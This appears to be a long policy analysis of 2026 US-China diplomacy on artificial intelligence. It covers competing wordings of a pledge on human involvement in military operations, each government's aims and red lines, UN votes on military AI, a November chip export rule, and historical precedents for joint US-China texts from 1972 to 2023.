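A nuclear strike is a major military operation by any definition, so all of Bessent's versions overlap with the Lima commitment. But someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by passing on a machine's recommendation. Replacing the Lima wording with Bessent's in a later text could therefore weaken the commitment on nuclear weapons while appearing to extend it to other military operations.

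The differences between Bessent's own versions are just as important. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a human would often be too slow. A rule that humans must be involved in "any" military decision could ban that automatic mode, which neither navy is likely to give up. A rule limited to "major" actions would avoid this problem, so it is probably closer to what either government could accept.

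The version about launching an operation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a commander sends 500 drones to attack a port, and they choose their own targets for six hours. The attack would comply because a human was involved in launching it. The "any military decisions" version would also require a person to be involved as the drones chose their targets. Under the version about autonomy, the attack might or might not comply, depending on whether the "major military action" is the whole attack or each strike within it.

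Cyber operations are hard to classify. An AI system that enters a foreign command network may do no visible damage, so the government that sent it could reasonably say the intrusion was not a major military operation. The other government might disagree if it finds the system, particularly if the network carries nuclear orders.

None of Bessent's versions addresses the main gap in the Lima pledge, that AI can shape the warnings and advice a leader receives. A president who orders a major strike because of a false AI warning is still involved in the decision. The version about "any military decisions that SI makes" comes closest, but software that classifies a radar track as a missile is making an assessment, and a government could argue that the decision comes later.

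### Did the November session of the AI Dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether the session took place. Neither Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview describes one, even though Bessent had led the American side in New York and had an obvious interest in announcing a second session.

The trip brought Bessent to China in the right month, so officials may have met during the summit without announcing it. The two governments could also count the presidents' exchange on AI as the one they had promised, which would fit The Korea Times' reading of the American text. In that case they met the deadline, but only with a conversation in which one published account has a single sentence from Xi on AI. If officials were supposed to hold a separate session and did not, both governments had missed the deadline by the start of December.

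### What is in writing and what is not

The table separates spoken accounts from published texts, which include official answers released by a government's own outlet, such as Guo's in May.

| Item | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Dialogue | Written, September | Written, September |
| An agreement to set up an incident channel | Written, September | Written, September |
| Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | Written, September | Not in the September list, which uses "AI" |
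| A protocol against misuse by non-state actors | Spoken by Bessent, May | Not in the May readout or the foreign ministry's later answer |
| AI in general must stay under human control | No matching text in September | Written as Xi's own view, November |
| A human must be involved in major military operations | Spoken by Bessent, November | Not in the Shenzhen readout |

Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both governments' accounts, and neither commits either government to change how its armed forces use AI. Xi's broad principle and Bessent's spoken account come closer to limiting what armed forces do. They overlap, but Xi expressed a general wish to keep AI under human control, while Bessent described a rule about launching military operations, so neither statement confirms the other.

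### What to expect from Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his Doral golf club near Miami. Reuters reported in November that the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce would probably be left to that meeting, and did not list AI among the unfinished business. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

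According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a commitment from the whole group looks unlikely. The US and Chinese governments could more easily publish another pair of texts, as they did in September. Those texts would confirm Bessent's account only if they specified which military operations count as major and whether a human must control them or only be involved.

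## What does each government seek, and what does it avoid?

Washington wants to manage the most dangerous risks of AI without giving up its technical lead. Beijing wants to manage them too, but it also wants the United States to stop using that lead to hold China back. Both governments have described most of their aims in public, but they are less open about what they want to keep out of the talks, so outsiders have to infer some of it from their votes, omissions and conduct.

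### Washington wants warnings, testing and a lead

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the AI talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. He said that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reports. He expected the two governments to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

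The exchange on testing goes further than the exchange of views promised in September. Washington risks fairly little by offering it, because sharing a method for measuring whether a model can break into a power grid reveals much less than sharing the model. The exchange could also make incident reports easier to interpret, since a warning about a "dangerous" model means little if the two governments measure danger differently.

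Bessent told the same audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* notes that he made no commitment to limit how fast AI advances.

The American agenda is mostly about hackers, accidents and misuse. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that, before the September talks, the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. AI in nuclear command does not appear in that list or in the reported parts of Bessent's speech.

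Bessent has been just as open about wanting to stay ahead. In May he said the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). If the lead makes talks safe for Washington, it is unclear what would happen to them without it. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) gives several estimates of the gap. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, put it at three to six months, and earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models. Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said in August that China might start to dominate at the frontier by the end of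 2026 or in 2027.

Trump worries more about rules than about the technology. On 14 September he called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president. By early November he had softened a little. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," but he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. In fact, China regulates AI algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. But those rules mainly cover what AI produces and who is responsible for it, so Trump could still argue that they do little to slow Chinese developers.

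The administration objects most strongly to regulation by international bodies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies, and Kratsios repeated the objection the day after the September summit texts came out. The administration probably accepted bilateral talks with Beijing because they create no institution that could later make rules for American companies.

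### Beijing wants control, recognition and access

In a position paper on military AI submitted to a UN weapons conference in December 2021, China asked states, particularly major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also opposed using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. The paper does not mention Taiwan, but Beijing considers the island its own territory, so Chinese diplomats could cite that passage against AI-enabled American weapons there.

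Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative's military passage calls for prudence, but much of the rest is about access to technology. It opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It also supports an international AI institution under the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang went further and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Washington rejects almost exactly these kinds of body.

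Xi emphasized human control in both Shenzhen and Washington. Bessent's "human judgment firmly in command" sounds very close, and both men were talking about AI in general. But "human control" may also have a domestic meaning for Xi. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. A government with that aim has reasons unrelated to the risk of war for wanting AI under control, and it wants its own officials to hold that control.

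Beijing has a more practical reason to talk about cyberattacks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, says that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later feared that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, while Chinese telecom and logistics networks stayed exposed. Both governments want talks on AI and hacking, but Beijing is partly worried about being shut out. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, suggests that Washington should at least consider letting China use such models for defence, which goes further than anything in Bessent's reported speech.

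China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that Xie asked the two countries to make cooperation the main theme, keep differences under control, and cooperate more in trade, technology and exchanges between their peoples. He also said that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it". Bessent, by contrast, had singled out a few risks to manage.

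China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2024 it asked the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least to issue a political statement. Beijing presents this as the most useful step towards reducing nuclear risk. Such a commitment would not solve the problem of AI errors in early warning, because a government that believed a false alarm would think the other side had already fired. It could then start a nuclear war while thinking it was keeping its promise.

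### What Washington keeps out

Trump and Bessent have said fairly plainly that they want to avoid limits on AI development. The size of the American lead helps explain why. Suppose that American models are eight months ahead and both countries agree not to build anything more capable than today's best American model. Even if both sides complied fully, the Chinese companies would catch up eight months later and the United States would lose its lead. Washington would also have to trust the Chinese companies to stop there.

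**Bargaining over chips.** Greer said in September that the AI talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them. Stanciuc describes these controls as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Trump has been more flexible than the exclusion suggests. In late 2025 he decided to let Nvidia sell Chinese buyers its H200, a good but not top-of-the-range AI chip. That was a concession in the wider relationship, even if nobody offered it in an AI negotiation.

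**No first use.** The Biden administration considered both a no-first-use policy and a narrower promise that nuclear weapons existed only to deter nuclear attack. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review rejected both because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Trump agreed in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war, but that statement does not restrict first use. American drafters therefore must watch for AI texts that introduce no first use indirectly. For example, a promise that AI will never support a "first use" of nuclear weapons would sound like a safety measure but come close to accepting China's policy.

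**Beijing's line on Taiwan.** Washington has long said that it "does not support" Taiwan's independence, and Chinese officials have pressed it to say that it "opposes" independence, which would commit the United States to a side. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump still used the older wording. This is good evidence that Beijing had not obtained the change by then, because Chinese drafters would have had every reason to report it. In the same account, Xi tells the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. It is fairly safe to infer that American officials would refuse such language in a text on AI.

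### What Beijing keeps out

China openly refuses to negotiate over the size of its nuclear force. In August 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said that asking it to join disarmament talks with Washington and Moscow was "neither reasonable nor realistic", because the two larger powers should reduce their arsenals first. The Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads. The United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile. In Shenzhen, Xi accepted a dialogue with both powers on reducing nuclear risks. This is a change, but it does not commit China to discussing warhead numbers.

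Analysts usually infer a second reason, that secrecy helps protect a smaller force. China, for example, has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields, and in late 2025 the Pentagon estimated that somewhat more than 100 held missiles. An attacker who doesn't know which silos are loaded has to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that takes about 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,700 that the United States has deployed. With a reliable list of the loaded silos, the attacker would need only a little over 200.

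Talks on AI in nuclear command could raise the same problem even if they did not cover warhead numbers. To explain how a human stays in control, Chinese officials might have to describe which sensors feed the warning system, how long an officer has to check an alarm, and how orders reach the missile brigades. An American planner could use each answer to find weak points. American officials have similar secrets, but they can risk disclosing more because more of their weapons would survive if they disclosed too much. This suggests Beijing would accept a general promise of human control much more readily than a discussion of how that control works.

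China has also said, mostly in general language about monopolies and coercion, that it opposes limits that favour the stronger side, but it is less obvious which limits those are. A ceiling on capability would favour China as long as it is behind, as the eight-month example shows. A freeze on the number of advanced chips would preserve the American advantage, and so would strict rules against **distillation**, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American models this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's embassy had called a similar accusation in April "baseless". If American negotiators raise distillation as a safety issue, Chinese negotiators will probably see this as an attempt to slow China down.

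Analysts also think that Beijing does not want talks confined to military matters while the chip controls stay. This is the weakest of its supposed red lines. Chinese officials often complain about the controls, but in September Beijing agreed to the AI Dialogue even though Greer had said days earlier that chips were excluded. Beijing seems to want chips discussed, but not enough to refuse talks that leave them out. The AI Dialogue is not confined to military matters, so Beijing has not yet had to choose between military-only talks and no talks.

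### Votes and summits since 2023

The texts each government accepted or rejected in multilateral forums are a useful check on these stated aims. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China endorsed the short, general call to action at the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration there, with more detailed practices for armed forces.

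| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | For | For |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

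China stopped endorsing the REAIM summit texts when they became more specific, and the United States stopped when its president changed. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

The American reversal is sharpest at the United Nations. Only Russia and North Korea opposed the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later the United States voted against its successor, arguing that it might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The association connects the vote with Trump's aim of winning the AI race and the technology industry's dislike of international controls.

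Washington also opposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution passed in committee by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted no. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

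The resolution calls for "human control and oversight" to continue over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, according to the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in their 2022 paper, yet all three voted against the resolution, most likely because they objected to which countries proposed it and in what setting. The resolution treats human control as a temporary measure "pending" the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers is planning, and it lets states without such weapons set expectations for those that have them. The vote is therefore much better evidence that Washington does not want the General Assembly to supervise it than that it has given up on human control.

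China's abstention is harder to interpret. The resolution goes beyond the Lima statements by covering the whole command system, so Beijing may have thought the text interfered too much with its own forces. It may also have wanted to avoid voting against a proposal popular with developing countries. China has often abstained on such questions, including in 2023 on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported. The nuclear command resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, so neither government can avoid it for long.

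Beijing is far more active when it drafts the text itself. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, China's fourth since 2021. According to 第一财经's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the foreign ministry said the resolution calls for a stronger UN role, protects developing countries' right to use technology, and urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations. The obvious target is the American chip controls. China's use of a disarmament committee to argue for access to technology supports the view that it does not want to separate security from export controls.

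The division over the UN's role extends beyond weapons. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which dealt mainly with civilian AI, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 another UN committee approved a draft on the non-military governance of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The EU regulates AI more heavily than almost anyone, so objecting to a UN text does not necessarily mean opposing regulation.

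### The chip rule of November 2026

Six days after Bessent's speech, and on the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips in other countries. Earlier controls covered shipping a chip to China but did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on the same chip in Malaysia.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the main changes. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with parent companies in, China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Without the parent-company test, a Chinese firm could rent computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,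 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operators. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer. Nvidia would need a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. It would probably also need one because of the customer, even if the data centre were outside the five listed countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

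The rule's timing and authorship were both awkward for the AI talks. The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect at once, but Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department was thus leading the talks on shared AI risks while it wrote the newest restriction on China's access to AI chips.

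Beijing responded on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning an attempt to enforce American law in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

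Both ministries said that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, without specifying which agreement they meant. They most likely meant the one reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Triolo describes it as a pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, especially American controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths. He also thought the May summit had failed to reaffirm it. Washington can reply that the rule only closes a gap in older restrictions, which is how the official announcement presents it. That reply is reasonable, but the pledge as Triolo describes it depends on how the other side sees a step, and Beijing clearly saw this one as an escalation.

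China had protested in public and kept the option to retaliate later, but the dispute did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention chips, although Xi asked both sides to address each other's concerns on trade.

### Could Washington trade chips for safety commitments?

Greer's statement rules out, for now, a simple bargain in which Washington eases some chip controls and Beijing promises to report AI incidents promptly. Even without that statement, there are good reasons to doubt that the bargain would work.

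An American concession on chips would be hard to take back, because Chinese companies could keep using delivered chips for years even if Beijing stopped reporting incidents after six months. Rented computing power would suit such a bargain better, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer in minutes, but the November rule makes that access harder to offer.

China may also want the chips less than Americans assume. Lee reports that after Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing slowed purchases while officials argued about whether the chips would make China too dependent on American technology. The deal was still stalled in May. In the same forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced chips AI depends on, so each purchase also ties Chinese AI to Taiwan. Beijing's demand seems to be partly about status. It wants Washington to stop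 treating China as a country that must not have certain technologies, and a licence to buy second-best chips does not achieve that.

Congress is another obstacle, because many lawmakers think the existing controls are too weak. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China and require the Commerce Department to track where AI chips end up. Trump could probably still loosen a rule, but Chinese negotiators would know that a future Congress might reverse the change.

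### Divisions inside each government

The American divisions are unusually visible. Bessent said publicly in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, adding, "I understand both sides of it." The Commerce Department replied in a joint statement with the Justice Department that it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. That may have been part of the same dispute, since agencies rarely say publicly that someone else wrote their regulations.

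The Treasury is not consistently softer on China than the Commerce Department. Bessent wanted faster action on Megaspeed, but the Treasury may be more open on investment. Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China, also writing in DigiChina's forum, thinks the Treasury is slower than other key agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment and technology. The Board of Investment, which Bessent will chair, would give him more say over which technologies count as sensitive. The Treasury can therefore offer China cooperation on some technologies while imposing restrictions on others.

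Chinese officials argue in private, so evidence about their divisions comes mostly from outside analysts. Lee describes security hawks, who see American chips as a stopgap at most, and officials who want faster development and are willing to import more. She suggested watching how many H200s arrive to see which group was winning. The same tension affects AI safety, because Beijing worries about powerful AI agents but also sees them as a chance to leap ahead of the United States. The foreign and commerce ministries condemned the November rule on the same day and for much the same reasons, so the slight differences between their responses are not good evidence of a split.

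These divisions make it harder to treat any one speech as a government's settled position. The aims Bessent listed on 10 November are official American policy on the AI Dialogue, but he does not control the Pentagon, Congress or what the president says in public. Xi's position is more stable because other Chinese officials rarely contradict him in public, but it is so general that hawks and developers can both claim to follow it.

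### Where the aims overlap

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit. Both evidently saw some value in an agreement they could announce. Incident reporting and human control are the easiest subjects for an agreement, because neither requires the United States to slow its AI development or China to open its nuclear forces to scrutiny.

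| | Item | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sought by both | Human control of AI, in general terms | Stated by Bessent and Xi |
| Sought by both | A channel for serious AI incidents | Proposed by Washington; both governments' September texts |
| Sought by one | Exchange of methods for testing advanced models (US) | Stated by Bessent |
| Sought by one | A larger UN role in governing AI (China) | Stated; Washington opposes it |
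| Sought by one | Mutual no first use of nuclear weapons (China) | Stated; Washington rejected the policy in 2022 |
| Refused by one | Limits on the pace of AI development (US) | Inferred from Trump's and Bessent's remarks |
| Refused by one | Chip controls as part of the AI talks (US) | Stated by Greer; Trump's conduct is more flexible |
| Refused by one | Negotiations on the size of its nuclear force (China) | Stated |
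| Refused by one | Details of its nuclear command system (China) | Inferred from its secrecy and its smaller force |

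## Can the two governments issue one joint text?

The two governments can issue one joint text, and they have done so on subjects as sensitive as Taiwan and nuclear war. Of the five closest precedents since 1972, three were single texts. The other two, on nuclear targeting in 1998 and commercial hacking in 2015, were separate statements that reported the same understanding. In both cases the governments made a new promise about their own weapons or hackers, as they would in a text on military AI.

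### 1972: one document with two sets of views

Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 ended with the Shanghai Communiqué. The full text, the American Institute in Taiwan's *Shanghai Communique* (1972), has long passages that begin "The Chinese side stated" or "The U.S. side stated" and openly contradict each other. China backed the communist side in Vietnam and wanted all foreign troops to go home. The United States promised to maintain its ties with South Korea and Japan. In the much shorter shared part, the two governments stated that both wished to reduce the danger of military conflict and that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific.

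China declared Taiwan one of its provinces and demanded that American forces leave. The United States replied that it "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the strait consider Taiwan part of one China, and that it "does not challenge that position". It called full withdrawal an "ultimate objective" and said it would reduce its forces in the meantime as tension in the area fell.

Both governments could accept this format because neither had to adopt the other's view. In his memoirs, quoted by PBS, Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that the basic theme of the trip and the communiqué was to put off the Taiwan issue. The format also made sensitive phrases safer to use. The American passage, for example, called for "mutual respect" between countries, a phrase that worried the Obama administration four decades later when Xi used it.

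The communiqué led to practical results. A year later, in a second communiqué reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1973), the two governments agreed to open a liaison office in each other's capital. They established full diplomatic relations in 1979, though they still disagree about Taiwan.

### 1998: missiles aimed elsewhere

At a joint press conference in Beijing on 27 June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Each government then published its own version. According to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), the two countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". The Chinese account, reprinted by Beijing Review (2009), contains almost the same promise but introduces it with "In this spirit", referring to a "constructive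 strategic China-U.S. partnership". A Chinese official could therefore have argued that the promise depended on the partnership, but the American wording does not support that argument.

The United States had tried to reach the agreement in time for Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997, but the attempt failed because China insisted on a mutual pledge of no first use, according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). China dropped that condition in 1998. Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that when a journalist asked Clinton what he had conceded, Clinton answered that the American position on first use had not changed.

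The promise was easy to accept because it required so little of either government. Critics pointed out that nobody could verify it and that crews could retarget the missiles in minutes. Nobody outside the two militaries can say whether they kept it. The promise outlasted the phrase "strategic partnership", which Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, rejected. In 2022 both governments reaffirmed their earlier statements on targeting.

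The same summit produced a joint statement on South Asia, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *China-US Summit* (1998) reprints. Clinton and Jiang issued it shortly after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, but they made separate statements about their own missiles.

### 2015: a promise not to steal trade secrets

During Xi's state visit in September 2015, he and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets or other intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The White House published the promise in a fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), and China issued its own statement. Obama called the result a "common understanding" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015).

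Neither government had to admit anything. McConnell explains in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* that both already denied stealing trade secrets for their companies, so each could present the promise as its existing policy. The promise covered only theft for commercial gain, so the United States could still spy for national security. China had a more urgent motive, because a week before the visit Obama had said he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship if the two countries did not resolve the issue.

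McConnell thought the promise would be "merely window dressing" without work on compliance. The two governments therefore also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to have ministers review how quickly and how well they did so.

### Did Chinese hacking fall because of the agreement?

Chinese hacking fell steeply, but the fall began more than a year before the agreement. The best public counts come from the American security company FireEye. In FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), analysts tracked 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 they found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the counts for three months:

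| Month | Break-ins | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | 17 months before the agreement |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | Eight months after |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that this espionage had fallen 90% in two years and that, according to security executives and government advisers, China appeared to be keeping its promise.

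Nearly half of the fall had happened by July 2015, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. FireEye attributes the decline to several causes. Xi was centralising the military's cyber units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends. Several public reports in early 2013, including one by FireEye, had exposed Chinese hacking operations. In May 2014, just as the decline was beginning, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the department's work against economic espionage, stresses that indictment. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst quoted in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), thought China was "recalculating" how to use cyber espionage and had not given it up.

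The agreement may still have contributed. From April 2014 to July 2015 the count fell by about two a month. At that rate it would have been about 20 in May 2016, but it was below five, so something seems to have sped up the decline. That could have been the agreement, the threat of sanctions or the military reorganisation of December 2015. Three monthly counts are not enough to separate their effects, and the threat of sanctions probably helped to produce the agreement. FireEye also noticed a dip just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

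The counts are also a rough measure of compliance. FireEye could see only the networks its business gave it access to, so it may have missed quieter hackers. It found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement, but those break-ins did not necessarily breach the promise, because the hackers may have been after military secrets. Some of what they looked for, such as navigation technology, could have had military or commercial uses. In several cases, FireEye saw no data leave the network.

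By 2018 US agencies were giving different answers about whether China was keeping the 2015 agreement on espionage. In March the US trade representative found that China was violating it by still using cyber intrusions to obtain American companies' commercial secrets, Asia Times reports. The findings, published in summary by the USC U.S.-China Institute, also list at least eight times since 2010 that China promised not to demand technology in return for market access. But in July the State Department was still only "monitoring" China's adherence, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). The trade representative was building a case for tariffs, so the office had a reason to interpret the evidence harshly. China's commerce ministry had called the investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective", according to documents at the National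 Security Archive.

It seems that Beijing reduced easily detected commercial hacking for a while, under pressure that included the agreement, but that the restraint did not last. Issuing separate texts seems to have done little harm, because both governments had accepted the same core promise and the trade representative complained about what Chinese hackers did.

### 2022 and 2023: joint texts made from older ones

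On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed in a single text that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2022) also describes avoiding war between them as one of their "foremost responsibilities". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The statement did not require any of the five to change their weapons or plans, or China to limit its growing arsenal.

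It was still the first time all five had affirmed the principle together, as Moniz and Nunn pointed out in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022). They wanted the leaders to tell their governments to follow it up. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert. The sentence remained in diplomatic use, though, and Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in Shenzhen. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) notes that they remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade. Their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

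The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023), from November 2023, is far more detailed. In its 25 paragraphs, the two countries start a working group and aim for at least five large carbon-capture projects in each country by 2030. They also promise that their 2035 climate targets will cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China had previously set its main target for carbon dioxide alone.

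Each government got the phrases it needed. China got "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle of UN climate law under which richer countries should do more, and a reminder that each country sets its own target. The United States got mentions of methane and the other greenhouse gases. Much of the wording came from the 2015 Paris Agreement, which both could cite. The negotiators, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, were also unusually well prepared. They had already produced two joint texts in 2021, and Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* describes the 2023 statement as the culmination of a series of meetings that year.

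Both governments later announced the kind of 2035 targets they had promised, the United States in December 2024 and China in September 2025. But in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

The climate statement contained 25 joint paragraphs. Biden and Xi met at Woodside the day after it came out, but on AI they agreed only to hold talks and issued no joint text. The quality of the relationship cannot explain the difference, because the same two governments produced both results in the same week. Climate negotiators had decades of agreed language to borrow and two envoys who knew each other well, while AI negotiators had neither.

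### What a joint text costs

A joint text needs English and Chinese versions that both governments accept, and a dispute over a single verb can last for decades. The Chinese text of the 1972 communiqué translated "acknowledges" as 认识到, roughly "is aware". The 1979 communiqué used the same English verb, but its Chinese text used 承认, which usually means "recognise" and suggests that the United States had accepted China's claim to Taiwan. American officials said they went by the English. With parallel texts, each government can use its own wording even if the other objects.

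The order of the two countries' names follows a convention that diplomats call the *alternat*. The United States comes first in Kerry and Xie's English text, while China comes first in the bilingual version, Tsinghua University's *The Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*. The convention cannot settle whether the subject is "AI" or "super intelligence".

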